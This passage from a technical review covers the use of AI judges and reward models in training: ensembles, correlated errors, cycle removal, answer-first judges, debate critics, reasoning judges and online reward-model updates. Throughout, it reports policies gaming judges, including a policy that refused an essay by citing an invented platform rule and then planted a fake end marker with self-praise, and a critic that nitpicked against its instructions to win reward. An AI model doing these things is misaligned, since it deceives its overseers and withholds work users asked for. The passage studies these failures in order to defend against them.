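If each judge's errors have a variance of 1, the bound takes these values:

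| Panel | $v$ | 16 answers | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 1.00 | 2.35 | 4.29 |
| Nine judges, correlation 0.4 | 0.47 | 1.61 | 2.93 |
| Unlimited judges, correlation 0.4 | 0.40 | 1.49 | 2.71 |
| Nine judges, independent errors | 0.11 | 0.78 | 1.43 |

The bound grows slowly with the number of answers $K$. Doubling the bound requires raising $K$ to the fourth power, for example from 10 to 10,000. But searching over more answers can still cancel the benefit of using more judges, since nine correlated judges with 10,000 answers have a higher bound than one judge with 16. The selected answer's quality can fall short of the best available by up to twice the bound.

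These are upper limits, and they assume the errors keep the same spread throughout the search. Afrin and Shihab state that their guarantee does not cover a policy whose training changes the errors.

### Why agreement can't rule out a shared error

The variance penalty treats disagreement between judges as a warning sign, but disagreement reveals only the errors that they don't all share. If three judges each give an answer 8 points, its quality may be 8, or it may be 5 with each judge 3 points too generous. Afrin and Shihab prove in general that judges' scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the judges make on the same answers.

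Suppose each judge's error is the sum of a shared part $c$ and an independent part $u_j$. Then the variance of the averaged error is $\mathrm{Var}(c) + \mathrm{Var}(u)/J$, while the expected disagreement is $\frac{J-1}{J}\mathrm{Var}(u)$ and does not depend on $c$ at all. Take two panels of three judges:

| Panel | Shared variance | Independent variance | Disagreement | Variance of averaged error |
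|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 2.1 |

Panel 2 has a tenth of the disagreement and about twice the error variance. A penalty on disagreement would barely affect the answers that this panel overrates. Training with such a penalty could steer a policy towards answers that exploit errors the judges share, since answers that exploit only one judge would receive less reward.

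Researchers need outside evidence of quality, such as correct answers or human ratings, to detect an error shared by the whole panel. Another model's scores are a poor substitute, because random errors in those scores look exactly like a shared error in the panel. When Afrin and Shihab compared two outside judges from different families, the correlation between the judges' scores was 0.42 on grade-school mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. A panel's apparent quality on the open-ended prompts would depend on which judge the researchers treated as correct.

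When choices were checked against correct answers, stricter rules showed no clear benefit over the mean. Afrin and Shihab had five reward models choose among 32 solutions that a very small model had written for each of 120 mathematics problems. For 37% of the problems, at least one solution was correct. Choosing by the mean gave a correct solution for 10.0% of all problems, while the minimum and the variance penalty each gave one for 10.8%, a difference well within the margin of error. Using all five reward models improved on the average single one by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). Correct solutions were rare, so the test might have missed modest differences between the rules.

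### Training against a panel

Zhou tested an ensemble on a policy that had already learned to fool its own judge. The panel consisted of that judge and two from other families, and accepted an answer only if all three did, which is the minimum rule for yes-or-no verdicts. These are the shares of wrong answers accepted in one run:

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the training judge) | 65% | 91% |
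| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| All three must accept | 44% | 55% |

Over three runs, the panel's rate after training averaged 65%. The policy had never trained against Llama or Gemma, but they too became more likely to accept its wrong answers. On 117 questions, all three judges accepted a wrong answer after training although none had accepted the policy's earlier answer.

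Correlated errors explain only part of the panel's failure. If the judges' errors had been independent, the panel would still have accepted about 47% of the wrong answers, because each judge accepted so many on its own. In the run shown, the panel did little better than Llama alone and accepted only 64% of correct answers.

Zhou then used the unanimous verdict as the training reward. The share of wrong answers the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and accuracy did not improve. A Qwen3-14B judge outside the panel went from accepting 56% of wrong answers to 85%, so what the policy learned also fooled a judge it had not trained against. However, the outside judge is from the same model family as one member of the panel, which makes it a weaker check than an unrelated model.

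Zhou also gives a general argument that better voting rules would not help. If each judge is more likely to accept a wrong answer when the answer is more plausible, then so is any panel whose rule never switches from accepting to rejecting because one more judge accepts. Majority votes, unanimity and thresholds on the mean score all meet this condition. A variance penalty may not, since a higher score from one judge can increase disagreement, but the penalty is zero when all the judges give the same high score.

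Panels can share mistaken rejections too. Yue and Vance replaced their single judge with a majority vote of five equally strict judges. The majority rejected ten or eleven of the twelve correct training answers about the capitals of former states, and the trained policies then refused to name 85% and 95% of such capitals that they had known. For each of four judges the researchers compared, at least two of the other three also rejected 76–88% of the correct answers it rejected. Requiring unanimous acceptance without loosening the individual thresholds would have made this worse, because any one judge could then block a correct answer.

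### How a panel can create cycles

Averaging scores or taking their minimum cannot create a cycle, but a majority vote on each pair can, even if no judge's own ranking contains a cycle, as with the three readers in the Condorcet example. If three judges ranked three answers at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings (5.6%) would produce a majority cycle.

Judges with similar preferences produce fewer cycles, and nine judges who all prefer the longer answer produce none. A low cycle rate in a panel may therefore mean that its members are accurate or that they share a bias. A higher rate may come from the differences between judges that make an ensemble worthwhile.

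*Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines a panel of judges with cycle removal in a method called Preference Graph Ensemble and Denoise (PGED). An earlier version of the paper, *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators* (2024), describes the steps in detail. Each judge compares every pair of answers. PGED merges the verdicts into one graph, in which each arrow's weight is the support for the winner minus the support for the loser. It then removes the cycles with the same greedy heuristic as Liu and colleagues, but tries to minimise the total weight deleted rather than the number of arrows. Finally, it ranks each answer by how many others it can reach along the remaining arrows.

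Suppose three of seven judges rank the answers A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, A, B. A beats B by 5 to 2, B beats C by 5 to 2, and C beats A by 4 to 3, so the margins, used as weights, are 3, 3 and 1. The program deletes the arrow from C to A, which has the smallest weight, and ranks the answers A, B, C. The margins determine which arrow to delete, whereas a single judge's verdicts would not favour one deletion over another.

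The margins give the same ranking without the deletion, since each answer's margins add up to 2 for A, 0 for B and −2 for C. Merging therefore matters more than cycle removal in this example. It weakens random errors and systematic errors specific to one judge, such as a preference for long answers. Cycle removal then resolves the contradictions left in the merged graph. But if all seven judges prefer a wrong answer, the arrow for that preference has the largest possible weight and is the last one the program would delete.

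Hu and colleagues prove that PGED recovers the true order with high probability if the judges' errors are independent and each verdict is wrong less than half the time. For ten answers and a 30% error rate, their formula requires about 375 judges to guarantee a 95% chance of success. The formula is conservative, so fewer would probably be enough, but the main experiments used only three or four.

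In one experiment, Qwen2-72B wrote ten answers to each question, and judges chose the best. The table shows average scores over five benchmarks:

| Judges | Without cycle removal | With cycle removal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 52.0 | 53.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 52.7 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2-7B | 52.3 | 53.5 |
| These three, merged | 54.9 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2-72B | 53.1 | 55.0 |

Merging and cycle removal both helped, and three small judges together beat a much larger one. The benefit of cycle removal may partly depend on the ranking method. All the answers in a cycle can reach one another, so counting reachable answers cannot separate them until the program breaks the cycle. If Hu and colleagues also ranked the uncleaned graphs by counting reachable answers, adding up the margins instead might have closed some of the gap between the cleaned and uncleaned graphs.

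In another experiment, PGED selected training data from eight responses that Qwen1.5-14B wrote to each of 5,000 prompts. Llama-2-7B was then trained on the selected responses. Its average score from a reward model was 67.2, compared with 66.1 when the training responses were chosen at random and 66.7 when the longest was always chosen. Choosing by length therefore achieved about half of PGED's gain over random selection. The experiment selected responses only once, so the policy could not adapt to the panel's errors, and the results cannot show whether PGED resists exploitation during reinforcement learning.

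### When an ensemble is worth its cost

An ensemble is worth using when its members make different mistakes. The small reward models of 2023, whose rankings depended on their random seeds, largely did, and the three small judges merged by Hu and colleagues did better together than any one of them alone. This was much less true of Kohli's nine judges, which did no better as a group than their best member, and of Zhou's panel once the policy had learned to write convincing errors.

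A pairwise panel of nine judges needs 252 calls to compare every pair in a group of eight answers. Learned reward models in an ensemble, by contrast, can share most of their computation. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gave a single reward model three scoring layers and reports less over-optimisation than with an ordinary reward model. But the three scoring layers share the rest of the model, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that models with the same pretraining made more of the same errors.

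Developers can check whether a panel is worthwhile by having it score answers whose correctness they know, then calculating the effective number of judges and comparing the panel with its best member. They should repeat the check on answers from later in training, when Zhou's judges accepted many more wrong answers. If the judges' errors are too similar, replacing members helps more than adding them. Halving the correlation among Kohli's nine judges to 0.2 would raise their effective number from 2.2 to about 3.5, while adding similar judges could not raise it above 2.6, however many were added.

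## Changing how the judge reaches its verdict

An ensemble cannot correct an error that all its judges share, so researchers have also tried to make a single judge harder to fool. They have had the judge solve the problem itself before grading, read a critic's objections, reason before giving a score, or keep learning while the policy changes.

### Judges that answer first

Qwen3-4B, the judge that Zhou's policy learned to fool, answered 93% of the problems correctly on its own, but it usually accepted the trained policy's wrong answers. When Zhou told it to solve each problem independently and reject any answer it was unsure about, its false-positive rate was still 0.719.

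Zhou then made the judge write its own final answer before comparing it with the policy's, and counted the policy's answer as accepted only if the two matched. The false-positive rate fell to 0.012, even though the judge could see the policy's answer throughout. This test used 128 questions, so 0.012 is about one accepted answer, but a larger test gave a similar result. On all 1,319 test questions, a version of the judge that never saw the policy's answer accepted about 1% of the wrong answers and 97% of the correct ones.

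The matching rule comes with a guarantee, provided that the policy's answer does not influence the judge's. The judge can then accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake itself, so

$$\text{false-positive rate} \le 1 - s$$

where $s$ is the judge's own accuracy on the problems that the policy gets wrong. With an accuracy of 0.93, the ceiling is 0.07. The actual rate is usually lower, because two wrong answers often differ. The bound also exposes judges that only appear to work independently. A rate of 0.719 is ten times the ceiling, so the policy's answers must have influenced the judge that Zhou had merely told to solve the problems.

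Zhou also trained policies with rewards from the version of the judge that is not shown the policy's answer. In three runs, this version accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, whereas the ordinary judge's false-positive rate had risen sharply on the same questions. Its false-positive rate also stayed below 1% with Gemma-3-12B as the policy and Qwen3-4B as the judge. The policy's accuracy hardly changed in the first experiment, but even rewarding correct answers directly had raised it by only 0.03. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how much a policy can learn from this reward, although it is good evidence that the reward resists exploitation.

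The matching rule removes every error caused by an answer's presentation, since length and tone cannot change whether two final answers match, but it leaves the judge's own mistakes in the reward. A policy that maximised this reward would reproduce the judge's answers, including the wrong ones. This is a serious limit when the policy could become better than the judge. Kenton and colleagues' policy, for example, became more accurate than its judge even with ordinary verdicts as the reward.

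The judge needs only modest extra compute if it solves each problem without seeing the policy's answers, because it can then compare that one solution with every answer in the group.

The rule needs a final answer that software can match, such as a number. Two correct programs may have little text in common, so in Zhou's coding experiment the judge sketched its own solution but still had to evaluate the policy's program, and the bound no longer applied. When an 8-billion-parameter judge selected among 16 programs, the gap between its acceptance rate and the programs' pass rate fell from 0.38 to 0.23. For a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 0.59 to 0.64. Open-ended writing is even harder, because a good essay need not resemble the judge's. Zhou suggests that a judge could commit in advance to a list of criteria, but did not test this.

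### Training with a critic

A critic may help a judge that cannot reliably solve the problem alone. Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, added one to the mathematics experiment in which their policy had learned to impersonate the judge. The same policy acts as solver and critic under different prompts, first writing a solution and then a short critique of it. The weaker judge reads both, then votes eight times on the final answer. If six votes are to accept it, the solver earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Training updates the policy in both roles but never changes the judge.

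Accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 74.7% with the critic, compared with 72.6% without it and 77.3% when correct answers supplied the reward. The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the latter two. With the critic, accuracy also stayed near its peak for many more training steps, while without it accuracy declined. This stability may matter more than the extra two points to developers who cannot tell when to stop training.

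The judge's Matthews correlation coefficient fell steadily in the runs without a critic and stayed stable for much longer in the runs with one. The policy trained with a critic did not learn to impersonate the judge, although it still skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

Some of this stability may come from slower learning. The runs with a critic used a quarter of the learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained the policy to write solutions. The comparison pools three runs without a critic and four with one. It also treats several answers to the same question as independent, which overstates the certainty of the two-point difference.

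Adding the critic also created a new way to exploit the judge. In early experiments without word limits, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues then limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised any excess. The limits kept the game balanced, but they also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error in detail. The researchers think that without such restrictions, debate training probably leads to exploitation of the judge by default.

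The critic also learned to follow the reward over its instructions. Under one prompt, it was supposed to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. Later it rarely did, and it sometimes objected to trivial ambiguities in a problem's wording, because it received a higher reward whenever the judge rejected the solution.

A second round of argument helped only when the judge was weakened. When the researchers turned off the judge's hidden reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than 50 words, letting the solver answer the critique brought accuracy almost back to the level of the normal judge with a single critique. With the normal judge, letting the solver answer made no difference in preliminary tests.

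### When a critique improves the verdict

A critique is useful only if the judge can learn from it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models without training any of them. The stronger model in each pair solved programming problems or the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, and the weaker model judged whether its answers were correct. In the baseline, called consultancy, the stronger model defended its answer unopposed. In the debate version, the stronger model also acted as a critic that could agree or disagree with the answer.

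The table gives the improvement in macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives equal weight to correct and wrong answers. The last two columns show how often the judge did its own checking when its verdict was right.

| Stronger model and judge | Task | Gain with critic (points) | Checked, consultancy | Checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
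| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

In the three pairs where debate helped, the critic was better than the unaided judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims. The false-positive rate fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critique instead of checking it. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule. Simpler instructions for the judge also cut the first gain in the table from 14.0 to 7.3 points. But developers could test whether their own models meet both conditions before using debate.

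One critique provided nearly all the benefit. Adding rebuttals changed at most 6% of the verdicts in the three successful pairs, so using a single critique is the more efficient way to label answers.

The results do not carry over directly to reinforcement learning, because no policy could adapt to the critic. In preliminary experiments by Kenton and colleagues, using a critic that did not learn alongside the policy worked about as well as using no critic, or worse. A policy can probably learn to fool a fixed critic much as it learns to fool a fixed judge.

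### Judges that reason before scoring

Reasoning before scoring might help a judge notice mistakes it would otherwise miss. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* tested this on general requests, with the large model gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge, scoring answers from 0 to 9. The researchers trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce those scores. Some scored answers immediately, while others first wrote out their reasoning, which they had learned to do by imitating the gold judge's reasoning.

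Judges with and without reasoning agreed similarly well with the gold judge on existing answers. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, a 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning scored 87.8 and a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.9. But in training, every judge without reasoning led to severe reward hacking, according to the gold judge. Using a larger one only delayed the hacking, and with the largest, KL penalties with weights from 0.001 to 0.1 did not prevent it. Policies trained with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges earned higher and higher scores from the gold judge, with a sharp rise after 700 to 1,000 steps.

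The sharp rise came from a trick that a trained Llama-3.1-8B policy used on the gold judge. When asked for a 350-word essay on habits that lead to success, the policy refused, citing an invented platform rule against writing essays. It then added a fake end-of-response marker, followed by a note praising the refusal. The gold judge gave this full marks. The policy used the same strategy in all 100 outputs that the researchers inspected, and rewriting the gold judge's instructions to target the strategy did not help.

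This policy also scored highly with another judge, but the high scores did not reflect better answers. With GPT-4.1 as the evaluator, it scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%.

One experiment used a reward similar to the group rankings in cycle removal. A reasoning judge compared every pair among eight answers, and each answer's reward was its win rate. The resulting policy scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on Arena-Hard's difficult prompts, almost level with OpenAI's o3. It had learned to invent requirements that its own answer satisfied and add them to the user's request, so that the competing answer appeared incomplete.

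On the difficult prompts, Arena-Hard's instructions require the judge to write its own answer before comparing the other two, but GPT-4.1 was still fooled. Answering first seems to offer little protection unless a rule ties the verdict to a match with that answer. In another test, the gold judge wrote a list of criteria for each request before seeing any answers. This raised the 14-billion-parameter judge's agreement to 89.7, but policies still learned to exploit that judge. It did not reason, so the result does not rule out that criteria could work for judges that do.

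Imitating the gold judge's reasoning was essential. Reasoning judges that learned only from its scores led to the same rise and fall as judges without reasoning. Imitation probably also passed on the gold judge's weaknesses, so the policy found tricks that worked on both judges, whereas the other policies exploited errors specific to the smaller judge. If so, part of the apparent advantage of reasoning comes from errors that the smaller judge shares with the gold judge.

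Reasoning can still remove errors caused by hasty judgement, but it takes considerable compute. The researchers used 32 A100 GPUs to run the judge, as many as they used to train the policy. Comparing every pair of answers took about six times as long as scoring each answer once.

### Updating the reward model during training

The established remedy for a stale reward model is to retrain it. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, describes a cycle in which people label the updated policy's answers, developers retrain the reward model on those labels, and policy training resumes. It calls the procedure effective but expensive. In simulations with a gold reward model, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that over-optimisation decreased from round to round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds and over-optimisation never disappeared.

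*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proposes R2M, a method that needs less computation and updates the reward model at every training step without new labels. As the policy processes an answer, it produces internal numerical representations called hidden states. R2M feeds these to the reward model through a small added module. After each policy update, it trains this module and the scoring layer to prefer the highest-scoring answer in each group over the lowest-scoring one. The rest of the reward model stays fixed, which keeps the extra computation small.

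The table shows results for Llama-3-8B on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares the policy's answers with a baseline's. The training algorithm was RLOO, a relative of GRPO.

| Reward model | Win rate | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 22.6% | 1,899 |
| Fixed | 30.2% | 2,186 |
| Fixed, after extra training on labelled pairs | 32.2% | 2,172 |
| Only the scoring layer updated | 31.8% | 2,150 |
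| R2M with noise in place of hidden states | 26.4% | 2,276 |
| R2M | 38.2% | 2,011 |

The hidden states contributed, since replacing them with noise removed the benefit. The reward model's accuracy on a separate set of labelled comparisons also rose, from 72.3% to 78.6% with this policy and to 77.4% with a smaller one. The shorter answers suggest the policy relied less on padding.

But R2M has no outside source of information about which answer is better. Suppose the reward model gives a correct answer 1 point and a longer, wrong answer 2 points. The update treats the wrong answer as the better one and widens the gap between the scores, which strengthens the preference for length. The hidden states may help the reward model track how the policy's answers are changing, but they cannot show that its ranking is wrong.

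A second part of the training objective has a similar limitation. Huang and colleagues added it to widen small gaps between scores, but it standardises the scores first, so the size of the gaps has no effect on it. It favours groups in which one answer scores far above the others.

They also did not plot an independent measure of quality throughout training. Their evidence against over-optimisation is that the policy moved further from the reference policy than with a fixed reward model and still did better at the end. To correct a systematic error, the updates would need labels from a source without that error, such as people, software tests or an answer key. The labels should cover the policy's latest high-scoring answers, because exploitation appears there.

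### Combining these defences with cycle removal

None of these studies combined its method with cycle removal, so every combination here is untested.

A judge that first answers the question itself gives each answer a score of 1 if it matches its own and 0 otherwise, and these scores cannot form a cycle. Developers could still use pairwise comparisons, with their cycles removed, to rank the matching answers by clarity. Once all the answers in a group match, only that ranking would affect training, so it should count only when the judge's criteria concern something the developers really want.

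Debate could supply a critique of each answer before the judge compares them in pairs. A group of eight answers would need eight critiques and 28 comparisons. Comparing in pairs might itself be a weakness. In a test by Kenton and colleagues, the policy exploited a pairwise judge faster than one that evaluated single solutions, although that test didn't include a critic.

Reasoning judges would be the easiest to combine with cycle removal, because they can already compare every pair of answers. But cycle removal would not stop a trick that always fools the judge. An answer that beats every other answer in its group has no losses, so it belongs to no cycle, and the program keeps all of its wins.

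A reward model that learns during training assigns scores, so its preferences contain no cycles. Cycle removal could instead clean each new batch of human comparisons before the model is retrained. It might be more useful there than on an AI judge's verdicts, because human labels tend to contain more random error. This would only hold if people compare enough pairs from the same group to reveal the cycles.
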